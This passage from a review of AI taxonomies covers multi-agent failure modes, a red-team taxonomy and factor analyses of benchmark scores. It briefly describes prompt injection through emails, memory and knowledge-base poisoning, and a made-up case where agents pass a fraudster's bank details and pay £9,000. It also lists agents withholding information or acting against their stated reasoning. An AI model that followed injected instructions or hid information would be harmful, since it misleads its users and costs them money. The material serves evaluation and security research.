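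The scheme also covers only technical causes. It has no label for a police procedure that allows an arrest based on a machine translation, though the procedure is arguably as much to blame as the software for what happened to the man. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that their labels reflect machine-learning engineers' point of view, and they planned to bring in people from other fields.

### Reading transcripts until nothing new turns up

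Researchers can see much more than a journalist can if they have a system's trace, which is the complete record of an AI agent's steps, messages and tool calls on one task. In 2025 Mert Cemri, of the University of California, Berkeley, and others used traces to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A multi-agent system divides a task between several AI agents, so one might write a program and another test it.

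The MAST team used grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. Researchers who use it begin without a list of categories. They read the material and attach a short description, called a code, to each passage that seems important. They compare each new passage with those already coded, merging codes that describe the same thing and splitting codes that cover two different things. They then choose further cases that might challenge the categories, and stop when new cases produce no new categories, a point called saturation.

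Six expert annotators worked on 200 traces from seven popular open-source systems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, or more than three million lines in all. The team counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve the objective of its task. They arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
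| Coordination between agents | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting in a way that does not match the stated reasoning |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This agreement is high, but the sample was small and the annotators belonged to the project, so people working only from the written definitions may agree less.

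Most of these labels describe something a reader can point to in the trace, but grouping them takes more interpretation. Losing the conversation history and resetting the conversation could look very similar in a trace, yet the first counts as a system design fault and the second as a coordination fault. A developer who looked only at the totals for each group might therefore change the wrong part of the system.

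Saturation also depends on the sample. When researchers stop finding new categories, they have probably covered the kinds of system they are reading about, but other kinds may fail differently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) tests this with agents that keep their information private from one another. In the systems behind MAST, the agents shared a workspace and a central program coordinated them. Three of MAST's modes (repeating steps, losing the history and resetting the conversation) depend on that shared process and have no counterpart among the private agents. The private agents also fail in ways that MAST does not cover, including "undiscovered capability". In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues likewise accept that a list fixed in advance cannot cover failures specific to an agent's role or subject.

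MAST's definition of failure also leaves out runs in which an agent completes its task but causes harm along the way. If the agent sends a customer's data to a stranger, for example, the run still counts as a success, and a researcher who studies only failed runs will never code it.

### Listing failures before they happen

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, pays much more attention to that kind of case. Bryan, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, describe how the team tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed their code, and looked for ways an attacker could exploit them. The team also interviewed outside developers and consulted other parts of Microsoft. Unlike the MAST annotators, they considered what could go wrong with systems that did not yet exist but that researchers were working on.

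The taxonomy classifies each of its 27 failure modes as a security or safety failure, and as "novel" or "existing". The 16 security failures damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. The 11 safety failures harm users or society, for instance by giving one group worse service than another. Novel failures occur only in agents, while existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

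The security purpose also affects how finely the team divided the failures. There are separate entries for planting false information in an agent's memory, planting it in a knowledge base the agent consults, and hiding instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. "Hallucinations", by contrast, is one entry for every kind of invented fact, and "misinterpretation of instructions" is another. The division makes sense for a security team, because protecting a memory takes different controls from screening incoming email. But anyone who compared the number of entries would overestimate the share of agent failures that attackers cause. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) lists its intended readers as engineers building agents, security and safety staff, and risk managers.

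Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work on the MIT repository, but Slattery and colleagues report that it had no role in the design or analysis.

The Microsoft team thought ahead, so it could include failures that no trace could have shown, such as "organizational knowledge loss". An organisation may lose skills or knowledge as it hands work to agents, but this would happen slowly and outside the system, and every individual transcript might look fine.

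Such entries are predictions and can be wrong. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls the first version "largely forward-looking" and reports that a year of testing confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and revealed failures the team had not expected. The announcement does not identify which predictions failed, so it is hard to judge how well the experts predicted failures.

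### The same failure in four schemes

Suppose a hotel chain uses three AI agents to pay its suppliers. A fraudster posing as the chain's laundry company emails an invoice and asks for payment into a new bank account. The reading agent passes the account number on without mentioning that it came from the email and differs from the one on file. The paying agent sends £9,000. The checking agent confirms that the amount matches the invoice, ignores the account number and reports no problems. A newspaper later runs a short story about the loss.

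Experts using the four schemes might label the case like this:

| Scheme | Likely labels | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human cause, intended, after deployment; security vulnerabilities and attacks | Which agent went wrong, and at which step |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Payment processing (known, and a new label); transformer, the design behind most language models (potential); unsafe exposure or access (potential) | The messages between the agents, which the newspaper never saw |
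| MAST | Withholding information; checking incompletely | The fraudster |
| Microsoft | Instructions hidden in outside content; loss of data provenance | The checking agent's mistake |

Some of these labels are debatable. The MIT taxonomy allows only one cause, and a coder who held the agents responsible would record an unintended outcome caused by AI. The repository was also built to classify published risks, so using it to classify an actual event goes beyond its purpose.

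If there had been no fraudster and the reading agent had miscopied one digit of the account number, the MIT labels would change to an unintended AI failure under "lack of capability or robustness". Microsoft's label for hidden instructions would no longer apply, and the case might fall under "hallucinations" instead. In MAST, "withholding information" would also no longer apply, but "checking incompletely" would stay, because the checking agent made the same mistake in both versions. That label is the most useful one for the developer, because comparing the account number with the one on file would have stopped the payment either way.

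A security team would still be right to distinguish the two versions, because a fraudster whose email worked will send more, whereas nobody deliberately repeats a copying error. MAST's labels would not help the team tell which kind of problem it had.

None of the labels in the table records the £9,000, although the hotel's managers would probably ask about it first and an expert could add a label for it. Pittaras and McGregor describe another taxonomy for the same incident database, from the research centre CSET, that includes estimates of severity and the groups affected. The need to judge severity is one of the best reasons to involve people in writing categories. If the payment system had also made 500 harmless formatting errors, counting cases alone would suggest a category for formatting and none for fraud, but an expert would give the single fraudulent payment its own category because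 of its cost.

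## Capabilities inferred from tables of benchmark scores

Researchers can also derive a taxonomy of capabilities from a table of benchmark scores by applying factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, with AI models in place of human test-takers. If mathematics and reading are separate abilities in models, the analysis may reveal this without an expert having to assume it beforehand. Studies have found anywhere from one to eight capabilities, and much of the disagreement comes from choices researchers make during the analysis.

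### From scores to factors

The analysis starts with the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the models' scores on the two benchmarks line up perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help to predict the other. Factor analysis then accounts for all the correlations at once by supposing that a few unobserved factors lie behind the scores:

$$B = LF + E$$

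$B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Researchers usually rescale each row so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. $F$ holds every model's score on every factor. $L$ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each factor influences each benchmark. $E$ is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effect of confusing instructions or mistakes in one benchmark's answer key.

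The software looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. If the factors are uncorrelated, the loadings imply this correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$:

$$r_{ij} = \sum_{c} L_{ic}L_{jc}$$

The sum runs over the factors $c$, so two benchmarks correlate strongly when they both load strongly on the same factor.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. One common method is parallel analysis, which John Horn published in 1965. It uses eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each factor accounts for. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and calculates their eigenvalues. Random tables produce some apparent factors because a few rows will correlate by chance. The researcher keeps the first real factor if its eigenvalue is larger than that of the first random factor, and repeats the comparison for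 each later factor. A simpler method, Kaiser's rule, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does.

Computer scientists often use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA also reduces a large table to a few dimensions, but as Kearns points out, it amounts to factor analysis with $E$ set to zero. Its components therefore have to account for all the variation in the scores, including effects unrelated to any general capability, such as those of a bad answer key.

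### One set of correlations, three descriptions

Suppose that many models take two mathematics tests and two reading tests. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.80, and so do the two reading tests. Each mathematics test correlates with each reading test at 0.64. At least three sets of loadings reproduce these figures:

| | Two abilities, both used in every test | A general ability plus a contrast | Two correlated abilities |
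|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of each mathematics test | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.85, 0.28 | 0.89, 0 |
| Loadings of each reading test | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.85, −0.28 | 0, 0.89 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

With the first set, the two mathematics tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and a mathematics test and a reading test at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second set gives the same correlations, as 0.72 + 0.08 and 0.72 − 0.08. In the third set, the correlation between a mathematics test and a reading test comes from the 0.80 correlation between the factors, and is again about 0.64 (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.80).

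Rotating the first set of loadings by 45 degrees gives the second. Each test can be plotted as a point with its two loadings as coordinates. Turning the axes changes the coordinates but not the points' relative positions or the correlations they imply. Reversing all the signs for one factor also leaves the correlations unchanged. The data therefore fit "two abilities" and "one general ability plus a contrast between mathematics and reading" equally well. Testing more models would make the correlations more precise, but it could not show which description is right.

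Rotation also changes how important each factor looks, so a claim that one factor dominates can depend entirely on the choice of axes. In the first description, each factor accounts for half of the variance that the two explain together. In the second, the general factor accounts for 90% of it.

Researchers usually leave the choice to a rule in the software. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated and looks for axes that give each factor a few large loadings and many small ones. Oblimin also looks for a simple pattern but lets the factors correlate, so it would favour something like the third description. Such rules make factors easier to name, but an easily named factor isn't necessarily a real ability.

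Evidence from outside the table can help more in choosing between these descriptions. If further training on mathematics raised a model's mathematics scores but did not change its reading scores, it would be natural to describe mathematics and reading as two separate abilities. A description in terms of general ability and a contrast between mathematics and reading could also fit this result, but only if the training had raised general ability and shifted the contrast by just enough to cancel the effect on reading.

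The other choices also matter in this example. PCA's first component accounts for 77% of the variance in the four tests, compared with 72% for the general factor in the second description, because PCA doesn't separate out the variance unique to each test. The second component has an eigenvalue of only 0.52, so Kaiser's rule would drop it and leave a single capability, even though a single factor can't produce correlations of both 0.80 and 0.64 here.

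Finally, researchers name each factor, usually by looking at which tests have the highest loadings on it. This takes as much judgement as naming a category in an expert-curated taxonomy.

### The first studies of language models

The studies from 2023 and 2024 cover models that are now well out of date, so they are more useful for judging the method than for describing current systems. The earliest, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), used scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The newest models dated from January 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The paper's first author, Ryan Burnell, later led the work on Google DeepMind's ten faculties.

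Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity and suggested three. After an oblimin rotation, the factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and they named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. Burnell had already labelled each task with the main ability it tested, and those labels guided the names, so the taxonomy draws on an expert's categories even though an algorithm did the grouping.

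The three factors fit the data poorly. The comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is best and researchers usually want at least 0.90, was 0.70. RMSEA, a measure of error that should be no more than 0.10, was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few models and ran a second, Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples. It also produced three factors with similar loadings. This agreement is some reassurance about the calculation, but both analyses used the same 29 models.

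The reasoning factor is the most doubtful of the three. Its highest loadings came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. A task of spotting toxic comments loaded at 0.83, while the two tasks that Burnell and colleagues had labelled as deductive reasoning loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28. They suggest, plausibly, that a model may need reasoning to avoid a tempting wrong answer on TruthfulQA or BBQ.

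But their published scores for each model suggest another explanation. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on this factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for about 78% of the variance in the scores, so the factor may mostly reflect what set them apart from the other models, such as size combined with training to follow instructions. The two are also closely related, so they hardly count as independent cases.

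The best evidence for separate abilities came from comparing the factors with how developers had trained the models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single general ability would not easily explain why the same training went with better scores on some tests and worse scores on others. The sample is too small to rule out other differences between the models as the cause, but the comparison adds evidence from outside the benchmark scores, which rotating the factors can't do.

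David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) tested the human categories directly using confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers decide beforehand which tests should load on which factors and then check the fit. According to Kearns, they began with 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. They then assigned the tests to abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

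They could not get this arrangement to fit. A structure with two factors did fit, with a CFI of 0.98. One was a general factor that loaded on every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the other mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. This counts against using the human categories to predict how models' scores will vary, but it isn't decisive, because most of the tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Tests that share a format and a style of question are unlikely to reveal separate abilities.

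In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) set out to predict how strong models would do on difficult tasks without paying to train any. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 models on a handful of standard benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%.

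Ruan and colleagues called these components general capability, reasoning and programming. The names are loose, since the reasoning component emphasises coding as well as mathematics. The sample also included models such as StarCoder, which was trained specifically on code, so the programming component may partly reflect differences in training data.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" uses components extracted from benchmark scores to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. The prediction used only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The components' names hardly matter for this purpose, since components can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows whether they correspond to separate abilities.

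### Eight skills or one

Later studies have used more tasks or more models, but their results have not converged. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks, with three prompt wordings per task. They kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and requiring that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. They then used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to propose names for the factors from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings.

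Some of the eight factors are easy to accept, such as "long-document comprehension", on which seven reading and summarising tasks load at 0.80 or more. The grouping also separates two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, that an expert sorting by format would have put together. They load most strongly on different factors, perhaps because GPQA requires graduate-level science and TriviaQA mostly requires finding facts.

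Other factors have much weaker support. The two highest loadings on "social and ethical judgment" are 0.38, for a task about toxic comments, and 0.33, for MMLU. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so this factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any test. MMLU tests academic knowledge and has little obvious connection with ethics, so the name fits the toxic comments task better than it fits the factor as a whole.

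Maimon and colleagues tested whether their eight factors were stable. Removing a random 30% of the models moved the factors by less than 14 degrees, and removing one task moved them by at most 2.4 degrees. However, they measured these angles after rotating each new solution to match the original as closely as possible. The test therefore supports the overall pattern of shared variance, but not the choice of these eight axes over others that would fit equally well.

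Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with PCA. They ranked 13 models by the average of each model's eight factor scores, then compared this ranking with Chatbot Arena's, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.28 for an average of PCA scores and 0.86 for a plain average of the original task scores. They argue that human voters reward only some skills, which is probably true. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to prefer factor scores to a simple average for predicting what people like.

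Their stronger result is that a model's full set of 44 scores can be estimated from only 12 tasks. They tested this on 20 models, leaving each one out of the analysis when estimating its scores. Only one estimate had an error above their threshold. The method works because the tasks overlap so much, and it doesn't require agreement on what the factors mean.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a very different number of factors in the scores of 156 more recent models on ten benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and using tools. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, so a taxonomy derived from these scores would have one category. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science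 questions.

These are the main choices behind the different counts, including those in Kearns's thesis:

| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard tests | Fit of patterns set in advance | 1 general factor and 1 other |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | A handful | Small number that covers most variance | 3 components |
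| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 factors |

The studies differ in too many ways to tell from the table which choice matters most. The number and variety of tests is an obvious candidate, because finding a factor requires several tests that share something the others lack. Ten benchmarks from ten different fields are unlikely to reveal eight factors, while a table with five summarising tasks will probably have a factor for summarising. Benchmarks on which every model scores close to 100% don't help reveal factors.

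Haznitrama and colleagues found limited evidence that the choice of tests matters. Models' scores on the group's own visual puzzles, in which a model must complete a grid of shapes, had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on standard benchmarks. This figure is very uncertain because only ten models were tested this way. If the result holds up, the single factor describes what those ten popular benchmarks have in common, and a broader set of tests would need at least one more factor.

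### Is the general factor just size?

Most of these studies found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The simplest explanation is that some models are bigger than others. Similarly, if a psychologist gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, the older children would do better at nearly everything, and factor analysis would produce a strong general factor that mostly reflected age. The psychologist would learn little from that factor about how ten-year-olds differ in ability.

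Kearns makes this argument about language models, whose size is their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, answering questions about a table of penguins and tracking objects as people swap them. His 4,395 models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The leaderboard closed to new models in March 2025 because its tests no longer suited the abilities that developers were working on, so the study describes an earlier generation of open models.

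In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size, and that the general ability Ilić and Gignac found is an illusion of the same kind.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. First, it includes size as an influence on the factors:

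$$B' = L[w_n \log n] + E$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters in each model, and $w_n$ gives the effect of size on each factor. Second, the model uses transformed scores $B'$ in place of the raw scores $B$. For each task, the transformation is, apart from constants,

$$\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}$$

where $c$ is the score a model would get by guessing. This stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. On a task with two possible answers, a rise from 75% to 79% adds 0.3 to the transformed score, while a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.7. The reason for the change is that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models get bigger, and ordinary factor analysis assumes straight lines.

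With both changes, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. According to Kearns, the first covers simple counting, parsing and judging sentiment, the second reasoning and common-sense intuitions, and the third keeping track of changes over several steps. He regards these factors as valid estimates of capabilities, to the extent that BIG-Bench Hard can measure them.

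The obvious question is which of the two changes split the dominant factor. Kearns also tried each change separately:

| | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Largest factor 72%; RMSEA 0.088 | RMSEA 0.089 |
| Transformed scores | Largest factors 41%, 37%, 14%; RMSEA 0.062 | Largest factors 41%, 36%, 14%; RMSEA 0.068 |

The transformed scores give almost the same three factors whether or not the analysis includes size, so the transformation must have split the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size. Rotation may also have contributed, since choosing different axes can turn one dominant factor into several of moderate importance.

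Model size also accounted for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in models' scores on the three new factors. If a strong relationship with size made the original factor merely a proxy for size, these would be proxies too. Kearns notes that scores on the second and third factors begin to rise only in larger models. The three factors could be different kinds of ability or stages of difficulty, with easy puzzles in the first group and hard ones in the third.

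In a more direct test in the thesis, Kearns used size to predict each model's score on each task, then looked at the correlations among the prediction errors before fitting the factors. If the general factor were only size, those correlations should have fallen close to zero. Their average fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the main factor, fell by about a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Models that do better than expected for their size on one task still tend to do better than expected on the others.

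Including size did improve one measure, the Akaike information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against complexity. With transformed scores, it fell from 222,038 to 218,743, where lower is better. This shows that a model's size helps to account for its scores, but not that the general factor consists only of size. RMSEA became slightly worse when Kearns added size, probably because his statistical model lets size affect the tasks only through the five factors, and some tasks seem to depend on size in other ways.

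Kearns then tested whether his factors predict performance on new tasks better than the PCA components that Ruan and colleagues use. He left out one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the missing task. He then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. His method had a lower error than PCA on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

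The gain over PCA was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), but that test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both came from the same 19 tasks. Comparing the methods task by task, using the errors Kearns published, gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is stronger evidence but still not convincing. About 70% of the total gap came from a single task, temporal sequences. Unlike PCA, Kearns's method includes an error term and size, and uses transformed scores from the start, so the comparison couldn't show which difference helped.

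Kearns is right that researchers shouldn't ignore size when they infer capabilities from the scores of models that range from tiny to huge. His results also show that the number of important factors can depend on whether the scores are raw or transformed. But the evidence doesn't support his stronger claim that the dominant factor is merely a proxy for size, and the three factors he proposes instead need testing on other benchmarks.

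His claim might hold up better for scale in a broader sense. The number of parameters is only one part of scale. The amount of text in the training data also matters, and a common estimate of the computation that training requires is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model learns from. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes as much computation as one with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Kearns's analysis treats the second as ten times larger. The general factor may therefore follow computation more closely than it follows the number of parameters.

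Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models that one developer had trained in the same way, the logarithm of training computation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the general component. The number of parameters may be just as good a guide, since it usually rises with computation within a family. The relationship between computation and the general component was looser across families because some developers got more capability from the same amount of computation, probably through better data and training methods.

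If so, "general ability" and "scale" are compatible explanations. Scale helps cause a model's performance, and the general factor summarises that performance. Similarly, age explains much of the difference between what five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds can do, but their abilities are still real. Because scale affects performance, though, a factor found among models of very different sizes may not help anyone choose between two models of similar size. For that, researchers would have to repeat the analysis on models trained with about the same amount of computation.

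Researchers would also have to decide which models to include. Psychologists can aim for a representative sample of adults, but as Kearns points out, it is not clear that language models form a population in the same sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, which would leave the weaker ones out of the table.

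## Failure categories found by clustering and by language models

A table of scores can also yield categories of failure if it has a row for each question instead of each benchmark, because an algorithm can then group the questions by which models got them wrong. Alternatively, a language model can read the wrong answers, describe the error in each and write categories that cover the descriptions. The quality of these categories depends on how accurately the language model diagnoses the errors, whereas clustering by results requires no diagnosis.

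### Grouping tasks by which models fail

Suppose four models attempt five tasks:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a wire measured in feet into 6-inch pieces | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Add 90 minutes to a time given in hours | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Give the year of a treaty | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Write a program that sorts a list | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
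| Name a bone from its description | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The wire and time tasks have the same pattern of results, and trouble with units would explain it. The programming and anatomy tasks also share a pattern, but they may have nothing in common except that every model failed them. An algorithm that works only from passes and failures would treat both pairs alike.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, applied this idea to 18 models and 2,664 tasks. The tasks come from six benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), MMLU (academic and professional exams), HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs), and IFEval (following instructions). The method has five steps:

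1. Keep only the hard tasks. Four recent models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) served as a filter, and at least one of them failed 1,253 of the tasks.
2. Record each task's passes and failures as a row of 18 numbers, and fill any gap with the average result of the model concerned.
3. Convert the text of each task into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, and join this list to the row of results.
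4. Compress the combined lists to 30 numbers each with a program called UMAP, then use another, HDBSCAN, to find dense groups of at least ten tasks. Tasks that fit no group count as noise.
5. Have GPT-5.4 name each cluster after reading the five tasks nearest its centre.

The joined list is

$$z = [\,0.1\,z_{\text{text}} \;\|\; 0.9\,z_{\text{results}}\,]$$

where the double bar means that one list follows the other. Distance calculations square the differences, so the text has only 1/81 of the weight of the results.

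The method produced 25 clusters and classified 3% of the tasks as noise. One cluster consists of word problems about people's ages. GPT-5.4 failed none of these, while Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed them all.

Saban reports that 86.7% of the clusters contain tasks from more than one benchmark, which would make benchmark names a poor guide to how models fail. But this figure may come from an earlier version of the taxonomy, which had 15 clusters. Thirteen out of 15 is 86.7%, while no whole number of the current 25 clusters gives that percentage.

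### How distinct the clusters are

A common measure of how well clusters separate is the silhouette. For each task, it compares the average distance $a$ to the other tasks in its own cluster with the average distance $b$ to the tasks in the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means the task is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. Zero means it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. FailureScope's average was 0.119. A task would score about that if its average distance was 0.88 to the other tasks in its cluster and 1.00 to those in the nearest other cluster. Many of these clusters must therefore be poorly separated from their neighbours.

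Saban tested whether the figure could have arisen by chance by keeping the cluster labels fixed and shuffling each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times. The average silhouette fell to −0.085, and no shuffle scored as high as the original. This is good evidence that models tend to fail the same tasks, but the result would be the same if the tasks simply ranged from easy to hard. The test can't show that there are 25 separate groups, because the algorithm fitted clusters to the original results but not to the shuffled ones.

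The number of clusters is also uncertain. The run for the shuffling test produced 23 clusters with a silhouette of 0.140, which Saban attributes to the clustering program's sensitivity to its random starting point. Resampling the tasks, however, gave almost identical groupings, with an average of 0.99 on an index where 1 is a perfect match. That check kept the lists of numbers fixed, so it did not test the choices made in producing them.

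One of those choices is how to fill the gaps. Filling them with averages gave the 25 clusters, but filling them with zeros gave 10 clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. Averages are still easier to defend, because filling with zeros treats missing results as failures, and the neater clusters may only reflect which tasks have complete results. A higher silhouette is therefore not enough reason to prefer one taxonomy to another.

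### Missing results and suspicious failures

According to Saban, 55.2% of the entries are missing. Twelve of the 18 models come from an archived public leaderboard that has no results for HumanEval, MBPP or IFEval. Each model's missing entries are all filled with the same average, so the tasks from those three benchmarks have identical values for these twelve models and can differ only in the scores of the other six.

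Four of those six are the models that Saban used as the filter, and all four failed 836 of the 1,253 hard tasks. MBPP supplied 453 of the 836. On these 453 tasks, only the results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can vary, so there are at most four patterns of results. Any finer grouping must come from the text of the tasks, even though the method gives it little weight, so the method sorts these tasks largely by topic.

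There is also reason to doubt that the 836 are all real failures:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks that all four filtering models failed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (Python) | 500 | 453 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 164 | 4 |
| MMLU (exams) | 500 | 356 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 500 | 0 |

Saban reports that four strong models failed 91% of one set of short Python exercises and 2% of another. GPT-5.4 failed 96% of a cluster of questions about business governance, while the much older Llama-3 70B failed 7%. A fault in how the benchmark ran or scored the recent models would explain these strange results more easily than a real weakness would, though Saban doesn't report any such fault. If there was one, much of the taxonomy describes the test set-up rather than the models.

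The cluster names have a separate weakness. GPT-5.4 assigned each cluster one of six failure modes that Saban had defined, such as "knowledge gap" and "reasoning failure", so this part of the taxonomy is expert-curated. Saban had GPT-5.4-nano repeat the assignment on the earlier version with 15 clusters. It chose the same failure mode for 11 of them, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.25. It also judged that only 55% of a sample of tasks matched their cluster's name, ranging from 93% for arithmetic clusters to 30% for parts of the largest cluster.

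### Finding a new model's weaknesses with fewer tasks

A taxonomy can still be useful if its clusters are blurred. Saban tested whether it could help evaluators find a new model's weaknesses without running every task. For each of the 18 models, Saban built the taxonomy from the other 17, tested the one left out on a small sample of tasks, and ranked the clusters from that model's weakest to its strongest. Saban scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of cluster pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.81 means about 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

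| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Tasks with the most uncertain results | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread across FailureScope's clusters | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Sampling from the clusters did best with 50 tasks, but it was slightly behind sampling from the benchmarks with 100 and well behind the uncertainty method with 500. It dropped from 0.81 to 0.74 with more tasks, which suggests that the results are noisy. The advantage at 50 tasks would matter to someone who pays for each test.

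The comparison favours FailureScope, because the goal is to recover a ranking of its own clusters. A method that samples every cluster should do well at that, even if the clusters describe poorly how models fail. The rule was to take at least three tasks from each cluster, which would require 75 tasks for 25 clusters, so the result for 50 tasks must come from fewer clusters or a looser rule.

Saban also predicted which clusters a model would mostly fail, by copying the results of the most similar other model. This gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. The result suggests that models resemble one another in which tasks they fail, but it could occur even if the clusters didn't have distinct causes.

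### The same method on conversations

Saban repeated the clustering on 363 conversations of different lengths, using only the results of five models: DeepSeek-v3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model tried each conversation five times. The method found six clusters with a silhouette score of 0.92 and classified about 26% of the conversations as noise.

The high silhouette score is less impressive than it looks because five pass-or-fail results can form only 32 patterns, and conversations with the same pattern have zero distance between them. The two largest clusters, 162 conversations that every model failed and 42 that every model passed, contain 76% of the clustered conversations.

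Some of the smaller clusters are more informative. GPT-5.4 was the only model to fail one cluster of 21 conversations, mostly the shortest ones, and Saban suspects a fault in the testing software. Finding such faults may be one of the best uses of the method, because when a strong model is the only one to fail easy tasks, the result is worth checking. Another cluster contains ten conversations that only DeepSeek handled well, which Saban sensibly treats as a lead for further testing.

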